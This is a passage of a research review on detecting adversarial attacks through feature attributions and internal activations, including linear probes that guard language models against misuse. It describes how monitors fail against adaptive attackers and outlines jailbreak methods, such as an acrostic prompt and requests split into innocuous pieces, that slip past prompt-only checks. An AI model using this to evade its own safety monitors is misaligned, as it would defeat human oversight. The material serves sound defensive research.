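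The recognisable neurons may matter less than the idea suggests. Strengthening them without weakening the rest caught only 8% to 19% of patches and glasses. Weakening the rest without strengthening them caught 71% to 99% of all attacks. The weakening formula is

new value = v × exp(−(v − μ) / 100σ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the recognisable neurons in the layer. A neuron one standard deviation above that mean loses only 1% of its value. But AmI also crops the edges of the other neurons' activation maps in pooling layers and stretches what remains back to full size, for example from 28 × 28 to 24 × 24 and back. Tao and colleagues did not test this step by itself. If it does most of the work, AmI resembles feature squeezing more than an explanation.

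They also did not test an attacker who knows about AmI. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) could not reproduce the published detection rates with the default settings.

### Network traffic and text

More recent work applies the idea to network intrusion detection, where attributions refer to named columns such as packet size. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025) used traffic from 105 smart devices. They calculated SHAP values for a classifier's decision on each record. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, on the SHAP values of unaltered records, so training required no examples of attacks. The detector flags a record if the reconstruction error for its SHAP values is larger than for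 99% of unaltered validation records.

The detector was tested on 10,000 altered records per attack. It caught 99.48% of those altered with the fast gradient sign method, 100% with PGD and 99.04% with DeepFool. It wrongly flagged 45 of 10,000 unaltered records.

These rates may simply reflect the change in the classifier's output. Sharma and colleagues describe using only the SHAP values of malicious records. SHAP values add up to the model's output minus its average output. If the average is 0.5 and the classifier gives an unaltered malicious record an output near 1, that record's values add up to about 0.5. If an attack makes the classifier call the record harmless, the output falls to near 0 and the values add up to about −0.5. The total alone would separate the two groups. If all the test records were malicious too, the detector may have picked up only this difference, and it might also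 flag ordinary harmless traffic, which gets an output near 0 as well. A test on a natural mix of harmless, malicious and altered records would settle this.

The attacks also came from image research, and Sharma and colleagues do not describe checking whether the altered records were still possible network traffic. None of the attacks targeted the detector.

For text, *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) tries to find the words that an attacker changed. It builds on a defence that classifies many copies of a text, each with most of the words removed at random, and combines the answers. The main test used 10,000 copies, each missing 80% of its words. The method certifies a minimum number of altered words that must appear among those it reports as most important. This guarantee improves as the method reports more words and weakens as the attacker changes more.

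### What an explanation costs

An automatic alarm has to explain every input, including the honest ones. The table gives the approximate amount of work for each.

| Method | Work per input |
| --- | --- |
| Gradient saliency map | One forward and one backward pass |
| AmI | One run of each of two networks |
| ML-LOO, CIFAR-10 image | 3,073 runs |
| ML-LOO, colour image of 224 × 224 pixels | 150,529 runs |
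| KernelSHAP, with Rajhans and Khawarev's settings | About 20,000 runs |
| *EnsembleSHAP* | 10,000 runs for the defence, plus under half a second for the explanation |

The KernelSHAP figure comes from 200 combinations of features, each filled in from 100 background records. Sharma and colleagues say their detector, which uses DeepExplainer, is fast enough for devices with little computing power, but they report no timings.

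At 1,000 runs a second, ML-LOO would take about three seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and two and a half minutes for the larger one. That is too slow to check every picture on a busy website, but it could be acceptable for the few inputs that a faster test has flagged.

### Can explanations help a person investigate an alert?

The detectors above turn explanations into a yes-or-no alarm, so nobody has to read them. Security analysts also use attributions directly. Rajhans and Khawarev say analysts rely on SHAP explanations to understand alerts and decide which to pursue, although attacks can make the explanations unstable.

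An analyst who knows what normal attributions look like might notice an odd one. In Sharma and colleagues' data, the time between packets ranked 33rd in importance for unaltered records and fourth after a PGD attack. These rankings come from averages over many records, so a single alert may not show such a clear change. Sharma and colleagues also published identical values for the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool in all 39 columns, probably by mistake.

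Explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, showed attacked ImageNet pictures to online workers and asked whether the network's label was relevant. When the workers saw the whole picture, at least four out of five accepted the wrong label for 22% of the images. When they saw only the eight regions that mattered most to the network, the share rose to 31%. The regions came from LIME, a method that hides parts of an image and fits a simple linear model to the results. Stock and Cisse count the increase as a benefit, because the explanation made the network's mistakes easier to understand. For someone trying to catch an attack, it is a drawback. The workers might have done better with the regions and the whole picture together.

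In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) asked 160 people to predict which of two labels a network had given to an image. Some were "natural adversarial" images, which are unaltered photographs that networks confidently misclassify. Without an explanation, people tended to assume that the network was right. The study's statistical model implies that saliency maps raised correct predictions on the natural adversarial images from about 26% to 49%, which is no better than chance, and lowered them from about 97% to 95% on images that the network classified correctly.

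That small loss matters when attacks are rare. Suppose the same rates held for a million images, 100 of them adversarial, and the network classified all the others correctly. The maps would help a person recognise about 23 more of the network's mistakes, but would also lead the person to doubt roughly 26,000 more correct answers. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), another user study, found that saliency maps gave people very limited help in predicting a network's output on new images.

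Results for security alerts are more encouraging, but they concern ordinary intrusions. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that chooses which facts about an alert to show and displays SHAP evidence for and against each possible type of intrusion. With it, 13 people who were not security analysts improved their accuracy by 21.1% and took 24% less time to judge alerts. The experiment did not separate the effect of the SHAP values from the effect of the choice of facts.

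Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested four styles of explanation on 12 analysts and 12 students. Participants judged alerts correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence, 71% with a short written reason and 78% with a description of what would have changed the AI's recommendation. Accuracy was highest, at 82%, with a confidence bar and an optional written reason. Novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically. None of the four styles used feature attribution, and no group worked without an explanation.

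Researchers often measure something easier than success at catching attacks, such as users' opinions of an explanation. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether saliency maps gave enough information and made them trust the classification. If the image had been attacked, high trust would be the wrong result.

Analysts may also want an explanation of the alarm itself. *FeatureLens* (2025) applies SHAP to an attack detector instead of the classifier to show which measurements of the image led to the alarm. These mostly describe fine patterns and sharp changes in brightness. An analyst who has time to read the explanation could use it to dismiss a false alarm caused by, say, a noisy camera.

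None of these user studies measured whether analysts can recognise an input that someone altered to fool a model. To test this directly, researchers could give analysts a realistic mix of altered and unaltered inputs, show attributions to half the analysts, and count the attacks each group catches and the unaltered inputs it wrongly flags.

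## Do explanation-based detectors hold against an attacker who knows about them?

The original tests of SHAP signatures, ML-LOO and AmI used only attacks that were not designed to evade them. Detectors that do well in such tests have usually failed against attackers who took them into account. AmI, the explanation-based detector that outsiders have examined most closely, failed even when the attacker ignored it.

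### The record since 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner re-examined ten detectors from seven papers. The detectors relied on second networks, statistical tests, or changes to the input or the network, and none used feature attributions. Carlini and Wagner considered an attacker who does not know that the detector exists, one who knows the method but not the trained detector, and one who knows both.

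Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed, even against the attacker who didn't know about them. All ten failed against the attacker with full knowledge of them. Five made the classifier no more robust, three made it slightly more robust, and two helped only on simple data such as MNIST.

One of the ten was a network trained to put attacked images in a separate class. On MNIST it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of it, but an informed attacker succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger on average. Another detector measures how much a network's output varies when random parts of the network are switched off. It caught 96% of two older attacks on MNIST, with under 1% false alarms. It still caught 60% of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack, which alone would have suggested a fairly good defence. Their second attack succeeded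 98% of the time.

Carlini (2019) concluded in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* that AmI is not robust. Carlini's attacks changed each pixel value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and all of them eventually got past AmI. This detection rate of 0% was lower than AmI's false positive rate, whereas Tao and colleagues had reported an average detection rate of 94%. AmI still stopped most single attempts, since the median number needed was 25, but that gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

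Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, partly defend AmI. They reproduced the 0% detection rate with AmI's default settings. When they made AmI strengthen the recognisable neurons more, it flagged all the images that had evaded it. But those images came from an attack on the default version, so the result does not show how well the modified version would detect a new attack made against it. They also gave no false positive rate for the new setting.

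Reproducing the detection rates that Tao and colleagues published for their detector, AmI, required a different setting for each type of attack. With the default setting, AmI caught 19% of one kind of printed patch instead of 97%. A defender cannot tune a detector this way without knowing which attack is coming.

Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) tested their explanation-based detector, PASA, against an attacker who knew about it. PASA adds noise to an image and measures how much the class scores and the attributions change. Its AUC fell to 69% when the attacker took both measurements into account.

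### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to doubt strong detection results. Its theorem covers detectors that either label an input or reject it. Such a detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Tramèr proved that a detector robust at distance ε can be used to build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 and never rejects an input.

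Given an input x′, the classifier works like this:

1. Run the detector on x′. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x′, search all the images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.

Suppose an attacker made x′ by changing x by at most ε/2. The search always finds an image, because x is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of x′, and so within ε of x. The detector never accepts a wrong label within that distance of x, so the classifier returns the right one.

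The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two errors but correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 detector has a claimed robust accuracy of 90% at 8/255, where rejecting an attacked image counts as a success. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at that budget, so the detector's claim deserved as much suspicion as a claim to have beaten the record by 11 points. Today's record at 8/255 is 73.71%, so a claim of higher robust accuracy for a detector at 16/255 would imply a new record for classifiers.

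Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, converting their results with the bound

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + false negative rate + clean error).

One CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which imply at least 56% at an ℓ2 budget of 4. The best classifier reached 10% at a budget of 2. On MNIST, the same detector's results implied at least 74% at a budget of 8.9. That budget is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often swap one real digit for another.

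The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors would imply a breakthrough in classification. One of the two exceptions, by Jha and colleagues, uses feature attributions, but its implied robust accuracy on ImageNet was only about 30% at 2/255. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as worst-case. The check therefore shows only that either a detector's developers unknowingly made a breakthrough or their attacks were too weak, without proving that the detector fails. Other researchers later broke a number of these detectors.

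### What the slow search leaves open

Nobody could run this classifier in practice. At a budget of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can usually take nine levels, so step 2 would have to search about 10²⁹³¹ images. The theorem therefore does not rule out a fast detector, even if no fast classifier is equally robust.

Tramèr doubts that this loophole matters much, because the classifier needs extra computation but no extra training data, and Schmidt and colleagues' results suggest that a lack of data limits robustness. But this isn't conclusive, since Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling laws predict gains from larger networks as well as from more images.

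In a related problem, detection can be easier than learning. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies how to recognise an input that triggers a hidden flaw planted in a model. When the model is a decision tree of moderate size and its inputs are random strings of bits, a detector only needs to reject inputs whose path through the tree is too long. Few ordinary inputs take such a path. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, at most 0.1% of random inputs end more than 20 steps down. This check needs no training examples, whereas learning such a tree generally needs many. Image classifiers lack this simple structure, and a planted flaw differs from an adversarial example, so the result only shows that a gap between detection and learning is possible.

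The theorem also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector that is robust at ε so, ignoring computation time, detection is easier by at most a factor of two in perturbation size. Certified defences come close to this factor of two. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier has a provable accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reaches 37% at 8/255.

Limits on classifiers carry over in the same way. In the earlier example from Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy could have at most 19% robust accuracy. A detector with 99% standard accuracy on the same data has the same limit when the attacker's budget is doubled. (Tramèr's paper has the budget halved here, apparently by mistake.)

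The proof requires a measure of distance in which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure of a patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not have this property, so the theorem does not apply to the patches and printed glasses on which Tao and colleagues tested AmI.

### When the explanation changes and the answer does not

Explanation-based detectors also rely on explanations that are themselves unstable. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) made small changes to 512 correctly classified ImageNet pictures without changing the predicted label, and compared the attribution maps from three methods, including gradient saliency. Randomly moving every pixel value up or down by 8 levels out of 255 left less than 30% overlap, on average, between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after. Changes designed to alter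 the map altered it much more. In one case, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the map highlighted a cloud above it.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered images to produce attribution maps of their choice. For example, they made changes to a picture of a dog that were hard to see but gave it the attribution map of a cat picture. This worked for six attribution methods, with 100 ImageNet pictures for each. The network's predicted labels did not change, and its outputs typically moved by about 0.001.

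They trace the effect to curvature. The inputs to which a network gives the same score form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to that surface. Moving along a flat surface leaves the gradient's direction unchanged, but a short move along a sharply curved one can turn the gradient by a large angle while the score stays the same. For example, moving a distance of 1 along the edge of a circle turns the perpendicular by about 6 degrees if the radius is 10, and by about 115 degrees if the radius is 0.5.

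In general, if h(p) is the gradient at p scaled to length 1, then

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, p₀),

where λ is the strongest curvature nearby and d is the distance measured along the surface. The proof covers gradient maps in networks with smooth units. Networks built from ReLU units have surfaces made of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, where the curvature has no limit.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the attribution methods are not necessarily wrong, because a saliency map measures the network's sensitivity at one input, and that sensitivity does differ between two almost identical pictures.

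Both experiments changed the explanation and kept the answer. An attacker who wants to evade a detector has to change the answer and keep the explanation looking normal, so neither experiment is direct evidence that this is possible. But the results show that the explanation and the answer are only loosely connected. They also point to a risk of false alarms, because noise in an honest user's picture can rearrange the explanation map too.

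### Explanation stability in security classifiers

Rajhans and Khawarey measured both kinds of stability for models that detect phishing and network intrusions. They tested three types of model on four datasets: a small neural network, a random forest (which averages the predictions of many decision trees) and XGBoost (which adds up small corrections from successive trees). They used five attacks, which could change each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

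Their explainability stability index (ESI) is based on D(ε), the average change in the SHAP values at budget ε:

ESI = 1 − average over all budgets of D(ε) / D(0.3).

The ESI is 0.5 if the change in SHAP values grows linearly with the budget, and close to 0 if the change has already reached its maximum at the smallest budget. The table gives the ESI for the tree models under ZOO, which estimates gradients, and Square Attack.

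| Dataset | Random forest, ZOO | XGBoost, ZOO | Random forest, Square Attack | XGBoost, Square Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing addresses | 0.287 | 0.111 | 0.230 | 0.117 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network traffic) | 0.142 | 0.068 | 0.184 | 0.155 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (network traffic) | 0.214 | 0.159 | about 0.105 | about 0.105 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 0.140 | 0.056 | 0.093 | 0.176 |

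ZOO barely affected XGBoost's predictions on the phishing data, yet the change in SHAP values averaged 89% of its maximum across the budgets. An attack can therefore fail to fool the model and still disturb the explanation that an analyst reads. For an automatic detector, this disturbance could usefully warn of a failed attack or add to its false alarms.

Under the ZOO attack, random forests had the higher ESI on all four datasets. When Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the experiment with five random seeds, this held in all five runs on UNSW-NB15 but in only three on NF-ToN-IoT. Under Square Attack, the order reversed on HIKARI-2021.

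The reversal exposes a weakness in the index, which measures how early the explanations change but not how much. XGBoost's SHAP values on HIKARI-2021 changed about ten times as much as the random forest's, but XGBoost got the better score because its values changed more gradually. Even the tenfold difference is hard to interpret, because the XGBoost values are in log-odds and the random forest's are in probabilities. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a probability by at most about 0.25.

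The attacks also ignored the rules that real network records must obey, and the study did not test a detector. The study supports the claim that explanations and answers do not always change together more strongly than the claim that one type of model has trustworthy explanations.

### Could steadier explanations fix this?

Dombrowski and colleagues reduced the curvature by replacing each ReLU unit with a smooth version only when calculating the explanation, so the classifier's outputs stayed the same. This largely restored the original maps. The smoothed explanations were also much harder to manipulate when the attacker targeted them directly. The method needs only one forward and one backward pass, while averaging the maps of 10 to 50 noisy copies gives similar protection but takes more computation.

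This is good evidence that smoothing makes explanations steadier, but a detector also needs the explanation to change when an attack succeeds, and smoothing might hide that change too. The working group at Schloss Dagstuhl faced the same dilemma. To settle it, researchers would have to build a detector on smoothed explanations and test it against an informed attacker, which Dombrowski and colleagues did not do.

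For text, the guarantee in *EnsembleSHAP* holds whatever the attacker knows, as long as the attacker changes only a limited number of words. The guarantee relies on the vote among shortened copies of the text. If each copy keeps 20% of the words, changing one word can affect only about 20% of the votes, and changing three can affect about 49%. If 90% of the copies originally voted for the right label, the attacker has to switch at least 40% of the votes, which takes at least three words. Every copy that switched contains at least one of the changed words, so some of those words provably rank among the most important. But every text has some most important words, so the guarantee helps an analyst find the altered words in a text already under suspicion, not detect that a text was attacked.

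### Does a detector at least raise the attacker's cost?

A detector can force an attacker who knows about it to make larger changes to the input, though the measured increases are mostly small. The best of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested, which switches off random parts of the network, forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large on CIFAR-10, but the changes were still invisible. On MNIST, the average ℓ2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which people could almost notice.

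Bhusal and colleagues argue that PASA increases the computation needed for an attack. An attacker who knew about PASA needed about 28 seconds per image, so one machine could still produce about 3,000 adversarial images a day. The added time might deter someone who needs millions of images, but not someone who needs only one image.

The 25 attempts per photograph used against AmI would matter more for a door lock that stops accepting attempts after three failures, but only if the attacker has no copy of the system to practise on.

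### How much do real attackers know?

Many defenders face attackers who know far less than the ones in these tests. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders have no access to a deployed intrusion detector's gradients and usually cannot query it. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that a real attacker had ever used gradients to evade one. A wider collaboration between companies and universities reached the same conclusion in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, mostly from a public list kept by MITRE. A recurring problem was that academics had staged the attack without malice, so it was unclear who would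 really want to carry it out.

This evidence supports using detectors against crude attacks, but the records would not include attacks that nobody noticed. Attackers could also change their habits if more companies relied on detectors.

Limiting what an attacker knows about a detector also protects it less than it seems to. Carlini's attacks on AmI succeeded without taking the defence into account, and most of the ten older detectors performed worse than claimed against an attacker who did not know about them. Even against the detector that held up best, 90% of attacks on MNIST succeeded without access to the trained detector.

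## What can a network's internal activations reveal about an attack?

Feature attribution traces an output back to parts of the input. A detector can instead read the activations of the layers between input and output. These can show that the network is in an unusual state, or in the state that harmful requests usually produce, though not which pixel or word mattered. Reading them takes little extra computation because the network already calculates them while producing its answer, whereas ML-LOO needs thousands of extra runs.

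### Distance from normal data

A classifier's confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether an image is normal. Suppose a network reduces every image to one number, with cats clustered around 0, dogs around 4, and a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The boundary between the labels is at 2. The network labels an image at 20 as a dog with near-total confidence, although it lies 16 standard deviations from the average dog.

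Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure this distance in a network's hidden layers. They record the activations f(x) of the training images and calculate the average μ_c for each class c. They also calculate a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how activations vary around their class averages. The score for a new image is

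M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, so a low score means an unusual image. Unlike straight-line distance, this distance gives more weight to shifts in directions where activations normally vary little. If two independent activations have standard deviations of 2 and 0.2, moving the first by 1 adds 0.25 to the squared distance, and moving the second by 1 adds 25.

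The full detector calculates scores at several depths in the network and adds them up, using weights that logistic regression learns from clean and attacked images. The table gives the detector's AUC for a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10.

| Attack in the test | Weights learned from the same attack | Weights learned only from fast gradient sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast gradient sign | 99.9% | 99.9% |
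| Basic iterative method (a multi-step version) | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| DeepFool | 91.6% | 78.1% |
| C&W | 95.8% | 93.9% |

(The paper's introduction presents the 95.8% as the share of C&W images caught at a 5% false positive rate, but the results table gives it as an AUC.)

The detector beat LID, the older method based on an image's neighbours, on all four attacks. It also performed well on two attacks missing from its training data, but much less well on DeepFool. All four attacks targeted only the classifier, so the results provide little evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker who also tries to keep the activations looking normal.

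A distance doesn't show which units an attack activated. Gorton and Lewis's counts of active autoencoder features provide some of this information, but a detector that relied on them would miss attacks that use the fast gradient sign method, which left the count almost normal.

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) applies the Mahalanobis distance to language models. Its detector learns the normal range from harmless and openly harmful prompts, then flags prompts that lie far outside it. The detector therefore targets jailbreaks that disguise a harmful request, and the model itself still has to refuse openly harmful ones.

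### How a linear probe works

A distance detector can work from examples of normal inputs alone. When developers also have examples of harmful ones, they can train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. A linear probe for a language model takes four steps:

1. Run the model on many harmful and harmless conversations, and save the activations h for each token at one or more layers.
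2. Use logistic regression to find weights w and a constant b such that p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)) is close to 1 for harmful text and close to 0 for harmless text. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and w·h measures how far the activations point that way.
3. Choose a threshold using separate harmless conversations. If one false alarm per 1,000 conversations is acceptable, set it so that only the highest-scoring 0.1% exceed it.
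4. Calculate the score as the deployed model processes each token, and block the conversation or send it for further checks if the score crosses the threshold.

The last step takes very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, gives an example with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. A probe that reads all of them needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues), found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model.

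Training is harder than the four steps suggest, because a label usually covers a whole conversation while the probe must score each token as it arrives. If two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry question but only one turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that question, even though it is harmless in both.

Anthropic's solution is to average the raw score w·h + b over 16 tokens and then give token t this share of the training loss:

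weight of t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ),

where z̄_t is the averaged score and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. With τ = 1 and averaged scores of −4, −4 and 2, the third token gets 99.5% of the weight. The harmless opening of a harmful conversation then hardly counts. In a harmless conversation, the same rule penalises any confident alarm heavily.

### False alarms and costs in practice

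Anthropic's production system looks for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a fine-tuned language model, and the final score combines both outputs. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the language model, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

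That 0.05% includes any correct alarms, so it isn't a measured false positive rate. But if nearly all the traffic was harmless, the false positive rate can't be much higher, and a million queries would produce at most about 500 false alarms. The system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a single larger classifier on everything. Roughly an eightfold reduction came with the switch to probes, and the rest came from the two-stage design and more efficient classifiers.

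Human testers then spent about 1,700 hours attacking the whole system. They found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the older two-stage version without a probe. At that rate, testers would find 1.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 48% of the time. The test therefore doesn't show that adding a probe made the system harder to break, but serious vulnerabilities were hard to find in both versions.

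Google DeepMind's probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that simple probes failed on long prompts. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in large amounts of computer code. If a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score +5, and the surrounding 900,000 tokens of code each score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone.

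Their chosen probe instead calculates a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest. This finds the harmful request, but a long harmless prompt contains hundreds of thousands of runs, any of which could cause a false alarm. One variant that used the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The table compares the chosen probe with the simple one and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model given the same prompts.

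| Test | Simple linear probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms: short everyday prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: short harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms: long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed: short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: long attacks | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
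| Missed: attacks that another model disguised | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. Using the probe and sending only uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. These findings helped Google deploy probes in Gemini. But the error rates come from test sets, and a rate of 0.7% would mean 7,000 false alarms in a million everyday prompts. A probe with that rate would need a second check before blocking anyone.

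*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes Reflection AI's probe, which follows longer sessions in which a model uses software tools. The probe has a small memory, so each score can reflect earlier messages, and it was trained on more than a million labelled passages. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages. Kimi K3, a language model reading the text, caught 72.7%. This comparison slightly favours the probe, because it also flagged 10.8% of harmless passages, compared with Kimi's 7.2%. But the probe also did better over the whole range of low false positive rates.

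At the same threshold, the probe flagged 5.4% of harmless test sessions and 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. A stricter threshold cut the rate for coding sessions to 0.09%, but the probe then caught only 65% of harmful passages.

The paper's headline figure, a 0.6% loss of output with 64 users, comes from running the probe on a fifth graphics processor (GPU) alongside the four that run the model. Output per GPU therefore falls by about 20%. When the probe shared the model's four GPUs, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

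### Do sparse-autoencoder features work better?

Superposition can spread a concept over many activations, so developers can instead train a probe on the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from those activations. People can often label these features, so such a probe might be easier to check than one with thousands of unlabelled weights.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that probes on autoencoder features did better than probes on raw activations on the same monitoring tasks. The paper recommended a third method when more computing power is available at the time of use. In this method, the model reads a question about the task before the probe reads its activations. It needed less training data and generalised well. The systems from Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI all use raw activations, so autoencoder features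 have yet to show the same advantage in a large deployment.

Individual neurons could help detect a new kind of attack when developers have no labelled examples of it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons based on the text that activates them and what they add to the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

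### Tracing why a jailbreak worked

A probe can flag a jailbreak without showing why it works. To investigate why, researchers can draw an attribution graph, which traces influence through the model. Zenity Labs, a security company's research group, made one for a prompt injection in a 36-layer model. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the likely output tokens, the interpretable features in between, and "error nodes" for activity that the features don't capture. The links show how strongly each node affects others. The graph had a replacement score of 0.45, meaning that less than half of the traced influence reached the output through features rather than error nodes.

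Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used such graphs to study a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of the words in an innocent-looking phrase, then asked the model to work out the hidden word and explain how to make one. The model wrote the word, began to give instructions, and refused only in a later sentence.

The graph suggested that separate features had each supplied part of the word directly to the output. The model had not combined the letters into the concept of a bomb before writing the word, so nothing in the prompt had triggered a refusal. Once the model had started a sentence of instructions, features that keep text grammatical and consistent favoured finishing it. The model had an opportunity to change course when the sentence ended.

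The study did not test a defence based on this explanation, but it implies that a monitor that reads only the prompt can miss such an attack. The probes that Kramár and colleagues tested read only prompts. Anthropic's classifier team reached a similar conclusion from attacks on its older filters, which checked requests and replies separately. Testers split requests into harmless-looking pieces, and the danger often became visible only when the model reassembled them in its reply.

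Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a classifier that reads each reply together with the request. Testers found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the separate filters. That is about half the rate, though two cases are too few for a precise comparison.

### Unfamiliar attacks

A probe learns from the attacks in its training data, and its performance can drop when the inputs change. Reflection AI trained its probe on long sessions with tools. On single requests from another benchmark, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2% of harmless ones at its stricter threshold. The language models that read the text did better than the probe on these requests at low false positive rates, although the probe had beaten them on long sessions. The chosen Gemini probe missed few known jailbreaks, but it missed over 40% of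 the attacks that another model had disguised.

More varied training data can help, but it has to be labelled. Alfano and colleagues used a language model to do this. When they read some of the passages from harmful sessions that the model had labelled harmless but their probe had flagged, many appeared to be harmful. Some of the measured false alarms may therefore be labelling errors, and a probe trained on such labels can learn the language model's mistakes.

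Adaptive attackers have defeated monitors of this kind, including the original JBShield. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop such attacks.

Reflection AI's most impressive result came from replaying attacks that had succeeded against its model without the probe. The team counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the reply, and the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the attacks were not adapted to evade it. Even so, for 16 of the 88 harmful goals, at least one successful attack went unflagged.
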